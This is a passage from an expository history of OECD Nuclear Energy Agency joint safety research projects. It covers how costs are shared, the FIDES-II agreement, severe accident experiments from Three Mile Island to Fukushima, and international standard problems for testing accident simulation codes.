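Most later projects followed LOFT's pattern. A country built a facility to answer a question of its own, finished the first programme, and then offered further tests to others to help pay to keep the facility open. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's statistics up to 2011, the average project lasted about four years, cost about €4 million and had 15 participating organisations, made up of seven safety bodies, six research organisations and two companies. The largest project cost about €9 million.

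The averages for duration and cost leave out Halden, LOFT and Cabri, a French project that tests fuel under sudden surges in power. These were among the biggest projects, so €4 million is typical only of the smaller ones. A wider count that includes LOFT and Cabri but not Halden comes to €207 million for 28 projects, or about €7.4 million each.

The host country typically pays half the cost, which would be €2 million in an average project. If the other 14 participants split the rest equally, each pays about €143,000, or €36,000 a year. An organisation working alone would need the full €4 million for the same tests, 28 times as much, and would first have to build the facility. The gap is far larger for a reactor like LOFT, which cost roughly 350 times an average participant's share to run for one year, even without adjusting for inflation since 1980.

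In practice, cost splits vary by project. In 1998, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offered to continue a series of tests at Sandia on how the bottom of a reactor vessel fails under a molten core. The NRC said it expected to pay $600,000 of the $2 million cost, or 30%. It had promised to pay twice that share of LOFT's costs.

Participants pay so little partly because the host has already paid to build the facility. They depend on a country that built it for its own reasons and is willing to keep it.

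### Reviews of facilities at risk

During the 1990s the NEA's safety committee, CSNI, grew worried that members were closing facilities that nobody would rebuild. It asked a group of senior experts which were worth saving. The group published its report in 2001, though CSNI had the recommendations by 1999.

Two of the facilities in immediate danger were PKL in Germany, a full-height model of a pressurised water reactor's cooling system, and PANDA in Switzerland, a set of large vessels for studying how gases spread through a containment. CSNI set up a joint project for both in 2001, with a budget of $4.7 million. It set up another for MACE, an American facility for testing whether water can cool corium on concrete. A few years later, members also intervened when Japan's Large Scale Test Facility (LSTF), a bigger model of a cooling system, was close to shutting down.

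After PKL was rescued, researchers used it to study a risk from small leaks. Steam can condense into water without boron after such a leak, and regulators worried that a slug of this water might enter the core and restart the chain reaction. The tests found that the water reaching the reactor vessel would still contain enough boron even in unfavourable conditions, and the NEA considered further experiments on the question unnecessary. Members kept using PKL in successive projects until at least 2020.

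The experts also wanted to keep SPES, another model of a cooling system, but its host country would not support it and CSNI could do nothing. FARO, used to study molten fuel falling into water, shut down as well. A second review, in 2007, was more selective and proposed four facilities for new joint projects. A separate review of advanced reactors led to a project at a Japanese gas-cooled reactor of the same general type as Dragon. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss of forced coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027* describes the reactor as the only experimental one of its type still operating in a member country.

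CSNI updated its review again in 2021, but the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Summary and Main Outcomes of the NEA Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects* (2024) acknowledged that members were still losing important facilities. Halden had closed, PKL was due to close in 2024, and LSTF was expected to follow. The main reason was a lack of money, as government bodies pay for most joint projects and some said they couldn't afford to join more. The reviews seem to have kept several facilities open for years, in PKL's case about two decades, but gave none of them a permanent source of income.

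### Was cost the main reason for cooperation?

The NEA says the cost of the research encouraged countries to cooperate because none could afford it alone. The NEA organises the projects and has an interest in describing them this way, so we should consider what evidence we would expect to find if another factor had mattered more.

New projects mostly don't cluster after accidents, which suggests that fear of accidents was not the main cause. After Three Mile Island, the United States changed what it tested in LOFT but kept paying for the reactor, and it looked for partners only when the money was running out. In the seven years after Chernobyl, the NEA started one new joint safety project, a study of the damaged vessel from Three Mile Island. More than twenty began between 2000 and 2010, when there was no comparable accident but the experts had just warned about facility closures. Fukushima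 is an exception, since it led to several joint projects on the accident. Fear may also have encouraged other kinds of cooperation, such as the operators' association founded three years after Chernobyl.

Regulators' need for consensus is a more serious rival explanation. If it was the main cause, regulators would have wanted to share tests even when they could afford their own, and they would have shared cheap projects as readily as expensive ones. Some evidence supports both predictions. By the early 1980s regulators wanted international agreement on whether emergency cooling was good enough, and a result is easier to defend when foreign experts have helped design the test. Twelve countries also share a database of fires at nuclear plants, which costs only about €80,000 a year and had no facility to save. Serious fires are rare, and each country has too few of its own to learn much from.

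LOFT fits the cost explanation better than the consensus one. Before 1982 other countries could use its results, and could have built a consensus on them, without paying for the reactor. They began to pay when LOFT was about to close. France, which had a large nuclear programme and its own test reactor, stayed out, although it would have been an important party to any consensus. The Americans and British also used the joint budget to run two different large-break tests, one based on American licensing assumptions and the other on British ones.

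Cost explains less about why states want the research at all. At the start of the 1980s, American regulators and then others decided that fuel was no longer a safety concern, and some stopped studying it for 10 to 15 years, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collective Statement Concerning Nuclear Safety Research* (2003). Halden offered shared fuel tests throughout that time, but the lower price did not help while regulators thought the question was settled.

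## The FIDES-II agreement and the rules for sharing costs, votes and data

Halden was one of several old test reactors that closed within a few years of each other. The others included OSIRIS in France, JMTR in Japan and NRU in Canada, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES‑II)*. In January 2018, five months before IFE gave up the Halden reactor, experts met in Paris to discuss the need for test facilities. The NEA launched the Framework for Irradiation Experiments, or FIDES, in March 2021. Its director-general, William Magwood, described the idea as bringing the surviving facilities together under one umbrella. A second agreement, FIDES-II, began on 3 October 2022 and took over money and activities from the first. Its members have since extended it to 31 March 2027.

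The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's FIDES-II agreement lists 28 parties from 14 countries and the European Commission. They include the American, Japanese and Swiss regulators, state laboratories such as France's CEA, and the utility EDF. Four are vendors or fuel makers: Framatome, Westinghouse's Swedish company, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and KEPCO Nuclear Fuel of South Korea.

Governments designate the parties to the contract, but one clause rules out treating it as an international agreement. French law governs the contract. Parties take a dispute first to the project's board and then to the NEA, if necessary up to the director-general. After that, they can go to arbitration in Paris only if both sides consent in writing.

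### From proposal to experiment

Most joint projects begin with one facility. Under the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2002 guidelines, the facility's operator usually proposes a programme, and the operator's country takes the proposal to the safety committee, CSNI. If CSNI endorses it, experts comment on the technical plan and the NEA finds out which countries are interested. NEA staff then draft an agreement and formally invite members to join. Participants can still change the programme after it starts, and some projects leave the last one or two tests open so that participants can design them after seeing the earlier results.

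FIDES-II members pay into a common fund for a three-year term before choosing among experiments at several reactors. Any party or group of parties with a special interest in an experiment can propose it. The proposers form the experiment's "core group", which must include the operating agent and contribute its own money, staff, fuel or other resources. The core group submits a written plan with a budget and timetable, a technical advisory group reviews it, and the governing board decides whether to approve it. If a core group has more than one member, the members also sign a separate agreement on dividing the costs and work.

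One such experiment, HERA, studies what happens to high-burnup fuel when the chain reaction surges. Researchers in France and Japan had already run such tests, but mostly with heavily corroded cladding and surges of 5 to 30 milliseconds. A surge in a commercial reactor would probably last 30 to 80 milliseconds. Corrosion and short surges both make the cladding more likely to fail, so the older results may be too pessimistic for modern fuel. Idaho National Laboratory runs HERA. The experiment's core group consists of the US Department of Energy, the NRC, Westinghouse, France's IRSN and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. Westinghouse provides access to the used fuel.

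The board can also slow an experiment down. P2M, a Belgian and French project, gradually raises the power of a fuel rod until the centre of the fuel begins to melt. The first test was due by summer 2023 but was delayed. In April 2023 the technical advisers recommended a checkpoint after two steps: a trial with tungsten pellets in place of fuel, and an examination of the used rod that would supply the first real sample. The board agreed to reconsider the whole experiment at that checkpoint.

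### How the members pay and vote

In its *Framework for Irradiation Experiments* (2020), the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) asked organisations for continuous support at a level "commensurate" with their contributions to the Halden project. Under the FIDES-II agreement, the parties owe about €27.1 million over two terms. The NRC owes the most, €3.84 million, and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute the least, €70,000. The NEA takes about €2 million for running the secretariat. Each party also pays for its own staff and travel.

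These fees pay for only part of the research. The agency values the work planned for 2024 to 2027 at about €30 million, and the budget for that term allocates about €16 million from the common fund, including money left over from the first term. The core groups presumably provide most of the rest, so their share would be close to the half that a host country usually pays.

Each party has one seat on the board, whatever it pays. The board tries to decide by consensus, which means that nobody objects before a deadline. If somebody objects, the proposal needs approval from parties that contribute at least two-thirds of the funds. The three American parties together pay about 22% of the money, the four French ones 19% and the four Japanese ones 17%. No single country can therefore block an experiment in a vote, but any two of these three can if their parties vote together. The four vendors and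 fuel makers pay only about 9% in total, so the regulators, laboratories and utilities can easily outvote them.

Every board member must approve certain decisions in writing, including admitting a new party, changing any party's contribution and altering the project's overall purpose. The Korean institute, which contributes €70,000, has the same veto over new members as the NRC, which contributes €3.84 million. Weighted voting keeps one objector from stopping the research, while the unanimity rule lets any party keep out a competitor.

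### Confidential information and ownership of results

The contract treats what a party brings to an experiment differently from what the experiment produces. A company that supplies a new cladding, for instance, may have to tell the other parties how it made the metal so that they can interpret the test. If the company marks this information as confidential, it keeps all rights to it, and the others may use it only for the project. A company that shares confidential information in conversation has five days to confirm in writing that the information is confidential. When the non-disclosure period ends, the other parties must return or destroy the information. The protection does not cover anything they already knew, found out independently or received lawfully from somebody else.

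An experiment's core group jointly owns the results. All the other parties may use them, but "exclusively for internal research and development". Framatome is not in HERA's core group, so it could use HERA's measurements to improve its own fuel models but could not sell them. The NRC used Halden data as evidence in a licensing hearing, but it is unclear whether a regulator outside the core group could do the same with FIDES-II results that are still confidential.

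The agreement has no clause separating safety research from capability research. It limits the work to peaceful purposes, and the experiments advance both. LOC-HBu, for example, continues the Halden accident tests on high-burnup fuel, which matter to regulators and to utilities that want to keep fuel in the reactor longer. Jean Smith of EPRI told the Nuclear Energy Agency that joint projects help its members deploy technology faster. As at Halden, the parties agreed on who owned the results without defining which experiments counted as safety research.

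### When outsiders receive the data

During the non-disclosure period, a party that wants to publish a result or show it to an outsider needs the board's written approval, and the outsider must sign a confidentiality agreement. The exceptions are organisations on a project's list of approved third parties, which can be much longer than its list of members. IFE's human factors project at Halden has only two Japanese members, the regulator and a utility research institute, but its list of approved third parties includes 15 Japanese companies, among them the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. The list also includes organisations from other countries, such as Rolls-Royce, several universities and the contractors that run the US Department of Energy's laboratories.

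The FIDES-II board can decide how long to keep results within this circle. If it sets no period, the results become available on 3 October 2031, nine years after the agreement took effect. Joint projects typically release their results three years after they end. If FIDES-II followed that practice and ended in March 2027 as scheduled, its results would become available in March 2030, about 18 months before the default date.

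Because the default is a fixed date, how long outsiders wait for a result depends on when researchers obtain it. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026), members saw measurements from the second high-burnup test at TREAT, a reactor in Idaho, at a meeting in April 2026. Outsiders would have to wait another five and a half years for them. A report on cladding from a Czech reactor is due in December 2029, less than two years before the default date, and examination of samples from the Temelín power plant will continue into 2032, after that date.

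The agreement gives no reason for the nine years. Commercial secrecy may be one. Participants in the agency's 2023 review of joint projects said that proprietary rights make it harder for vendors to exchange data as they come close to selling a product. A longer period might persuade vendors to share tests of new fuel that they would otherwise run privately. But nine years is also the sum of two three-year terms and the usual three-year wait. Counted from the launch of the first FIDES in March 2021, the nine years would have ended in March 2030, when the data would also have been released under the usual rule.

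A fixed release date can also help outsiders. FIDES-II has no planned end, and members are already preparing a term that starts in April 2027. If that term also lasts three years, no results would come out under the usual rule until 2033, and each further renewal would delay them further. Under the default, the results of the first experiments come out in 2031 whether or not the members continue.

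After the non-disclosure period, most joint projects send their data to the NEA Data Bank, a service that stores experimental results and supplies nuclear data and computer codes to scientists. The data are not published, but people who work for organisations in NEA countries can request them. Storing the data is expensive, and engineers need to know how an experiment was set up before they can use its measurements. Ki-Yong Choi of the Korean institute called preserving this information very urgent because many experts are retiring.

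The parties receive the results "as is", with no warranty that they are accurate or complete, and anyone who relies on them cannot hold another party liable. Without this clause, an operating agent might face claims from utilities and regulators over one faulty thermocouple. But members also have little recourse if somebody falsifies a test, as staff at Halden did in tests for private customers. They depend on the technical advisers and their own experts to detect any falsification. The parties planned to work out their approach to quality assurance during the project.

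### Joining, leaving and being kept out

An organisation can join FIDES-II only if its government belongs to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and designates it, and the board then admits it unanimously. The NEA's *Member countries* lists 34 states, which do not include China or India. Other joint projects have been more open. The human factors project at Halden, for example, includes the Shanghai design institute as well as the NRC and the US Department of Energy.

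Export controls, the national laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and technical information abroad, can keep an organisation out of a project even if all the other members would accept it. The 2023 review found that these controls may limit new membership in some projects, and recommended that organisers address this before a project begins. In FIDES-II, each core group's agreement must cover the export of nuclear materials and information. Export controls probably affect fuel tests more than human factors research, because fuel tests involve shipping nuclear material and sharing details of how companies make fuel.

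A party can leave more easily than it can join, by giving six months' notice. It must withdraw if it runs out of money and cannot find another source. A party that withdraws keeps the results produced up to its withdrawal, unless the board unanimously decides otherwise, and remains bound by the confidentiality rules. A party that breaks its obligations has 60 days after a formal notice to fix the breach, or it counts as having withdrawn. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a party that is meeting its obligations.

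### The loss of the Russian facilities

Russian organisations had been expected to play a large part in replacing Halden. The NEA's plans for the first FIDES listed a Russian loss-of-coolant test as one of the three most advanced proposals, and Russia was one of the 12 countries that launched the framework. The test used fuel containing gadolinium, which absorbs neutrons and lets a reactor run longer between refuellings. Vendors have used such fuel for more than 30 years, but researchers have much less accident data on it than on ordinary fuel. The core group was the Russian research institute RIAR, the fuel company TVEL and France's IRSN. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *NEA News 40.1* (2023), RIAR ran the test in its MIR reactor on 6 February 2022 and recorded the moment the rod failed. The researchers planned to finish examining the fuel by the end of 2022.

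Russia invaded Ukraine 18 days after the test. On 8 March the OECD's governing council suspended Russia and Belarus from the organisation's bodies (OECD, 2022). The council suspended Russia's NEA membership on 11 April, effective 11 May, according to Interfax's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended* (2022). The agency still lists Russia as suspended.

The agency's other members also lost access to research facilities. By 2024 the Nuclear Energy Agency counted MIR and PSB-VVER, a Russian rig for studying the cooling systems of Russian-designed reactors, among the facilities that international projects could no longer use. NEA members had shared tests at PSB-VVER from 2003 to 2008, before Russia joined the agency. Some members, such as the Czech Republic and Hungary, run Russian-designed reactors. Participants in the 2023 review named the shortage of test reactors as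 the main challenge for FIDES-II. The reactors still available, in the United States, Belgium, the Czech Republic and Japan, could not match what Halden had offered.

The OECD's decision was unrelated to reactor safety or to the Russian institutes' conduct in the project. A contract between laboratories and companies could determine who owned the measurements, but it could not stop governments from excluding a country from the project.

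### What vendors still keep private

FIDES-II makes it safer for competitors to share a test, but it does not require them to propose one. Vendors decide which fuel samples to offer, and they can still test a product privately, as they did at Halden, if they want to keep the results to themselves. Participants in the 2023 review wanted more vendors and utilities to join and to supply used fuel for testing. Some countries preferred to start working with fuel developers while a design was still far from the market.

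Companies and laboratories have built test facilities for small modular reactors and other new designs, but a number of these facilities do not accept joint projects. The review also found too little public data on these designs to support safety assessments. The NEA and the IAEA therefore began compiling a list of facilities whose owners would take part in shared research.

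## Severe accident research from Three Mile Island to Fukushima

When a reactor core melts, the accident is much easier to manage if the steel vessel around the core holds, because the molten material then cannot reach the concrete floor below. Between 1988 and 2007, NEA members funded five joint projects on whether the vessel would hold. The first studied the vessel at Three Mile Island, which had held. Together the projects cost about $30 million, less than the cost of running LOFT for one year.

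### Steel from the Three Mile Island vessel

For several years after the Three Mile Island accident, specialists badly underestimated the damage. In 1979 an engineering magazine reported that the fuel pellets were hardly damaged. By 1987 investigators knew that nearly half the core had melted and that some of it had run to the bottom of the reactor vessel (Rubin and Beckjord, *Three Mile Island*, 1994), but nobody knew how close the vessel had come to breaking. In October 1987 the NRC proposed a joint investigation, and eleven countries joined under an agreement issued in June 1988.

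The plant's owner gave the investigators access to the reactor for 30 days at its own expense, and the project could not afford an extension. Workers on a shielded platform 12 metres above the bottom of the vessel cut samples under water with tools that broke up the metal with electrical discharges. They had to avoid piercing or seriously weakening the wall. In the first half of the period they ran into unexpected problems and recovered nothing. By the end they had recovered 15 pieces of steel, each reaching about halfway through the 13.7 cm wall, as well as 14 nozzles and two guide tubes for the instruments that entered the core from below. The sampling cost about half of the project's $9 million.

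Laboratories in eight countries examined the steel's crystal structure to estimate how hot it had been. The structure begins to change at 727 °C, and at higher temperatures small grains appear, grow and disappear. Researchers heated similar steel to known temperatures for known times and looked for structures that matched the samples. They found a hot spot of about 1 metre by 0.8 metres, where the inner surface had reached about 1,100 °C and may have stayed there for 30 minutes. (The Nuclear Energy Agency gives about 1,300 kelvin, or roughly 1,030 °C.) Elsewhere the steel had stayed below 727 °C. Several laboratories independently arrived at similar temperatures, which made the result more credible.

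The investigators then calculated whether the vessel should have held. When the debris reached the bottom, it gave off about 0.13 watts of decay heat per gram, or roughly 2.5 megawatts in total. Samples of the debris suggested it had cooled slowly, over many hours. On that assumption, the models predicted that the vessel would fail within two hours by creep, the gradual stretching of hot metal under load, once the operators closed a valve and the pressure rose again.

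The vessel had held, and its steel showed that the hot spot had cooled quickly, by 10 to 100 °C per minute. Rubin and Beckjord thought that water had probably run into cracks in the debris and a narrow gap between the debris and the wall. Calculations suggested that even small channels would have provided enough cooling, but the safety codes of the time did not include this effect. The investigators had too little data to confirm the explanation or to calculate how close the vessel had come to failing. They were more confident in advising operators to keep supplying water after the core has melted and to keep the pressure low.

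### Breaking model vessels at Sandia

In 1998 the NRC offered to share tests at Sandia in which researchers heated and pressurised models of the bottom of a reactor vessel until they broke. Sandia ran eight tests for the NRC alone, then ran more until 2002 for a joint project of eight countries. The later tests used lower pressures and a large temperature difference across the vessel wall.

The model vessels broke where the stress was highest relative to the strength of the steel. An evenly heated bottom with no openings could stretch by about 30% before it failed, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency, but one with openings for instruments failed much earlier. When the outside of the wall was much cooler than the inside, the inside could reach a higher temperature before the vessel broke, presumably because the cooler steel kept more of its strength. Modellers used the measurements to check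 programs that predict when a vessel will fail and how large the hole will be.

### RASPLAV and the melting of real core material

Engineers also had a plan to help the vessel hold, called in-vessel retention, in which operators would flood the pit around the vessel so that boiling water carried away the decay heat coming through the steel. For this to work, the heat arriving at every point on the wall must stay below the critical heat flux, the most that boiling water can remove. Above that limit, steam covers the steel, which then overheats. Finnish experiments using heated water in place of corium found that a circulating pool delivers little heat to the bottom of the vessel and much more to the wall higher up. Fortunately, the critical heat flux also increases with height.

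Nobody knew whether real corium would behave like the water. To find out, the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow melted corium in the RASPLAV project, which ran from 1994 to 2000. NEA's *Successful first experiment in the Rasplav International Nuclear Reactor Safety Project* (1996) calls RASPLAV the agency's first nuclear safety project in Russia.

Moscow was a suitable place for several reasons. The Kurchatov Institute already had an agreement with the NRC for joint projects and staff exchanges on severe accident research, according to *Joint severe accident studies under US-USSR JCCCNRS*. The NEA wanted results that would apply to both Western and Russian-designed reactors. The NRC also valued its research in Russia for familiarising Russian specialists with Western approaches to safety (NRC 1997). Foreign money was presumably a strong reason for the Russian institutes to take part.

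RASPLAV cost $11.9 million. Fourteen OECD countries ratified the first agreement, and by the end 16 countries were taking part alongside Russia. The NRC contributed $932,000 to the first phase and expected to pay about $800,000 for the second, which would make its share about 15%.

In each large test, the researchers melted about 200 kg of corium in a container shaped like a slice through the bottom of a vessel. They heated the side walls by induction, because molten corium conducts electricity too well to be heated by passing a current through it, and used tungsten to protect the walls from the melt. This setup took longer to develop than expected. The institute had planned five large tests for the first phase but completed two, along with two smaller ones.

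The first large test took place on 9 October 1996. The corium was 82% uranium dioxide by weight, 5% zirconium dioxide and 13% zirconium metal, to represent a core in which steam had oxidised only 22% of the zirconium. In February 1997, a paper attached to Thompson (1997), *NRC Participation in the OECD/NEA Sponsored RASPLAV-Phase II Project*, reported that the early results broadly agreed with the earlier experiments and showed no new phenomena.

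Examining the solidified corium from the first two tests changed that view. The melt had started out uniform but separated into two layers, a lighter one rich in zirconium metal above a denser one rich in uranium. In the first test, the upper layer was about 15% less dense and took up about a fifth of the volume. Layers change where the heat goes, and Swedish experiments with other liquids suggested they could change the heat flowing to the bottom of the vessel by a factor of three.

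The researchers traced the layers to a carbon impurity from the manufacturing process. Carbon made up 0.3% of the corium, and nearly all of it had ended up in the upper layer. In the fourth test, on 6 July 1999, they kept corium with much less carbon above 2,500 °C for about three hours, and the pool stayed uniform. The third test had used fully oxidised corium, like that found at the bottom of the Three Mile Island vessel, with iron oxide added to lower the melting point. The iron attacked the tungsten, and 22 kg of corium leaked out. The team nevertheless concluded from its other evidence that fully oxidised corium forms a single liquid.

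The tests were also much smaller than a real accident. Engineers compare circulating liquids using the Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly buoyancy drives the flow relative to the effects that resist it. For a pool heated from within, the number increases with the fifth power of the depth, so making the pool five times as deep multiplies it by about 3,000. RASPLAV reached 10¹¹ to 10¹², compared with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ in a reactor, where the flow would be far more turbulent.

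*Application of the OECD Rasplav Project Results* (Tuomisto, Strizhov and colleagues, 2000) explains why engineers could apply results from water experiments to corium in a reactor, as long as the corium did not separate into layers. Uniform corium circulated much like molten salt with the same Rayleigh number, so results from other liquids could stand in for corium. Large experiments with water had already covered the Rayleigh numbers expected in a reactor.

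### MASCA and the molten steel

RASPLAV left out most of the steel that would melt inside a real vessel. Engineers had assumed that this steel would float on the corium as a separate layer, and they worried that a thin layer could concentrate heat on the vessel wall, which they called the focusing effect. If a layer of radius R and depth h loses no heat from its top, the heat that enters through its base, with an area of πR², must leave through its rim, with an area of 2πRh. The heat flux at the wall is therefore R/(2h) times the flux from below. In a vessel of radius 2 metres, a layer 50 cm deep would double the flux, while a layer 10 cm deep would multiply it by ten. Real layers also lose heat upwards, so the effect is weaker, but a thin layer could still deliver more heat than the water outside the vessel can remove.

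The MASCA project, which ran at the Kurchatov Institute from 2000 to 2007, tested what happens when molten steel meets corium. Its first phase cost $3 million, and the second about $1 million a year. The researchers found that the steel can sink to the bottom of the corium instead of floating on it. *MASCA Project*, by Asmolov and Tsurikov, explains that the steel draws uranium and zirconium out of corium that is only partly oxidised, which makes the metal denser.

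In the largest test, the researchers melted about 45 kg of corium and poured molten stainless steel into it from a second furnace above. The steel broke into fragments, absorbed uranium and sank. By the end, about 3.1 kg of uranium had moved into the metal, but the metal could have absorbed roughly another 2.2 kg. In the smallest tests, with about 300 g of corium, the process finished within 15 minutes. The researchers could not say how long it would take in a reactor, with many tonnes of each material.

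The sinking could make in-vessel retention easier or harder. If all the steel sinks, no metal remains on top to concentrate the heat. If only part sinks, the thinner layer left on top strengthens the focusing effect. The layers may also change places again as the metal oxidises. Al'myashev, Granovsky and Khabensky (2016), in *Oxidation effects during corium melt in-vessel retention*, found that the speed of oxidation determines when this second reversal happens.

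MASCA also showed that RASPLAV's carbon impurity was relevant to real accidents. In small tests, carbon separated the corium into layers only above a concentration of about 0.2%. Adding boron carbide had a similar effect, and many reactors have control rods made of it, with up to 900 kg in some boiling water reactors. Decay heat would also be spread unevenly between the layers, because radioactive molybdenum and ruthenium collect in the metal, while strontium, barium, lanthanum and cerium stay in the oxide.

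### From accident research to a commercial design

In-vessel retention was already part of a commercial product while these projects were running. Finland's regulator accepted it as the main way to manage a core melt at Loviisa, a plant with Soviet-designed reactors, and Westinghouse included it in its AP600 design. Researchers in California had built a test rig, ULPU, to study boiling around the Loviisa vessel, and later extended it to nearly full scale for the AP600. By 2000, designers were also considering the method for the German SWR-1000 and the Russian VVER-640. Westinghouse later used the method in the AP1000, which it has sold in China and the United States. The research was valuable to vendors because a reactor that keeps its corium inside the vessel can omit a core catcher like the one in the European Pressurised Water Reactor.

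The commercial interest does not seem to have weakened the cooperation. Countries with competing vendors, including the United States, France, Germany, Japan and Russia, stayed in RASPLAV and then joined MASCA. France and Germany took part although their vendors' new design relied on a core catcher. Specialists from seven countries helped assess how far RASPLAV's results applied to real reactor accidents, and one of them, from Fortum, the Finnish utility that owns Loviisa, compiled the report. According to the NEA (2020), RASPLAV's data stayed proprietary until 2003, consistent with the usual three-year wait.

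The members also kept funding the research when its results were awkward for the designs. They extended MASCA after its finding about sinking steel complicated the safety case for in-vessel retention. Most members were regulators and laboratories, though, so this is weaker evidence of what the vendors would have shared. The joint projects also left much of the engineering to others. The Three Mile Island investigation did not cover how insulation or supports might obstruct the water around a particular vessel, and designers studied boiling around their own vessels in separate programmes. Members could therefore share findings on how corium behaves without sharing a complete cooling design.

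The projects produced stronger evidence for in-vessel retention in smaller reactors than in larger ones. In 1998, a workshop of the NEA's safety committee concluded that it should work with large margins in reactors with an electrical output of around 600 megawatts. The AP1000 produces about 1,100 megawatts, and its larger core gives off more decay heat through a vessel wall that is not proportionately larger. Its vessel could still hold, but designers and regulators depend more on detailed calculations to show that it would.

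### Phébus FP and the behaviour of iodine

The Phébus FP (fission products) programme studied what escapes if the reactor vessel or cooling circuit leaks. IRSN's predecessor ran it with the European Commission from 1988 at Cadarache in southern France. It was not an NEA programme, but nearly all NEA countries took part.

Researchers placed a bundle of fuel rods about a metre long, with a control rod, in a small reactor. In a typical test, they first irradiated the fuel for about eight days to replenish its short-lived fission products. After a 36-hour transition, they heated it for about five hours until it broke down. Steam carried the released material through a model of the cooling circuit into a miniature containment, where instruments tracked it. Belpomo (2005) lists five tests between 1993 and 2004.

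The results of the first test differed so much from the predictions that researchers wondered whether the facility had a basic flaw. The second test, in 1996, used fuel from a working reactor instead of fresh fuel and confirmed some of the surprising results, according to *LWR severe accident simulation*. One surprise was that the fuel rods collapsed towards a molten pool at temperatures far below what specialists had expected, so codes based on the old assumption could wrongly predict when corium would reach the bottom of the vessel.

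Iodine was the other main surprise. It matters because the thyroid gland absorbs it, and because iodine gas is harder to trap than iodine attached to particles. *The objectives of the Phebus FP experimental programme and main findings* reports that silver trapped iodine under certain conditions, and that iodine also reacted with the paint inside the containment. Silver, which many control rods contain, can bind iodine in the water at the bottom of the building, but reactions with paint can produce iodine gases that remain in the air. In the last test, researchers replaced the silver alloy control rod with one of boron carbide, and most of the iodine in the containment's air was gas until they sealed the containment off. The control rod material could therefore affect both how corium forms layers and how much iodine people outside the plant might breathe.

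Modellers revised their codes because of the Phébus results, but questions about the chemistry remained. Later joint projects studied individual parts of the chemistry, since reactions are hard to separate in a test of a whole accident. A Canadian project that began in 2007 measured how iodine sticks to containment surfaces and comes off them. IRSN followed with projects at Cadarache on the remaining uncertainties in the source term, and the last of these projects was due to run until 2025.

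### Fukushima and the vessels that failed

The reactor vessels at Fukushima failed in 2011, and robots have since found debris beneath all three reactors whose cores melted. This is consistent with the earlier research, because the operators could not keep the cores supplied with water and nobody had flooded the space around the vessels beforehand. Boiling water reactors like those at Fukushima also have many openings in the bottom of the vessel for control rods and instruments, and Sandia had found that openings make a vessel fail earlier. The Nuclear Energy Agency nevertheless wrote in 2012 that researchers should check their earlier conclusions about in-vessel retention against the accident.

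Investigators at Fukushima started with calculations, not with samples as at Three Mile Island, because the radiation was too strong and the debris was out of reach. In the Benchmark Study of the Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which ran in two phases from 2012 to 2018, teams from several countries simulated the accidents with their own codes and compared the results. Agreement between codes is weaker evidence than a steel sample because the codes can share a mistake. For example, the models of the Three Mile Island vessel all left out the cooling inside the debris.

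Later projects therefore collected physical evidence. Between 2017 and 2022, the agency's members prepared to analyse fuel debris, studied its chemistry and gathered information from inside the damaged buildings. A successor project, FACE, took over in 2022, with a first term until 2025. The evidence is arriving more slowly than it did after Three Mile Island, where investigators had 15 samples of vessel steel after 11 years. The Fukushima plant's owner removed its first fragment of debris, weighing less than a gram, in late 2024, more than 13 years after the accident.

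A Russian radiochemistry institute in St Petersburg helped Japan by making and studying material resembling Fukushima's corium, and warned that its surface could turn to dust once it dried, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Russian scientists complete project to predict the properties of Fukushima corium*.

A newer joint project, COPS, is measuring the properties of corium until 2029. MASCA's researchers had listed some of these, such as density and viscosity, as remaining uncertainties. Russia's suspension from the NEA presumably excludes the Kurchatov Institute, which made many of the existing measurements, from the project.

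## International standard problems for testing accident simulation codes

Regulators, utilities and vendors all rely on accident simulation codes because nobody can test a full-size plant by putting it through an accident. *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations* (Aksan, 1993) lists licensing, operating procedures and plant design among the codes' uses. A mistake in a widely used code could therefore mislead a regulator in one country and a designer in another.

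A code for loss-of-coolant accidents simulates the whole cooling circuit. The user divides the circuit into volumes joined by junctions and adds the metal parts that store heat. At each time step, the code calculates how much mass, momentum and energy the water and steam in each volume gain or lose. These balances follow from basic physics, but the code also needs formulas for effects such as the friction between steam and water or the flow through a break. Researchers fit these formulas to experiments, often small ones that isolate a single effect, and the formulas may not hold when many effects occur together.

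Since 1973 the NEA has tested codes with international standard problems (ISPs), in which teams from several countries simulate the same experiment and compare their results with the measurements. In the first, teams calculated how a pipe of hot, pressurised water empties when one end suddenly opens. A later one, ISP-13, used a test from the LOFT reactor. The series had reached ISP-43 when Karwat (2000) summarised it for the agency.

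### From proposal to final report

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's safety committee, CSNI, first published its rules for international standard problems in 1977. Under the 2004 version, *CSNI International Standard Problem Procedures*, a lead country proposes an experiment and names a host organisation to run the exercise. The experiment can cover a whole cooling circuit or a single effect, and the host can also use a real event at a power plant. A CSNI working group chooses among the proposals, partly by checking whether suitable codes exist, and the committee approves the choice.

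Within about six months, the host sends every team a specification with drawings, dimensions, materials, the position of each instrument and a list of the quantities to calculate. According to the guide, the drawings should be exact, with "no assumptions on what is important", because a host who leaves out a minor pipe is assuming that it doesn't matter.

In an open problem, the teams can see the measurements before they finish their calculations, while in a blind problem the host withholds them until the teams have submitted their predictions. CSNI recommends blind problems where possible. Even in a blind problem, the teams need some information about what happened in the test, since heaters and valves rarely behave exactly as planned. The guide suggests that teams first build a model using the planned starting conditions, then receive the measured ones and run the model again with very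 few other changes. That way, a difference between the planned and actual starting conditions can't explain a bad prediction.

Each team reports which version of the code it used, how it divided up the rig and whether it changed the code. It should use the default settings and follow the developers' guidelines, or explain why not. The host plots all the calculations against the measurements and holds a workshop. The teams then try to explain the largest discrepancies by varying their inputs. Specialists, preferably ones who took no part in the exercise, review the final report, and four people sign it before CSNI approves it. The guide allows about two years for this.

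### ISP-50 and the broken injection line

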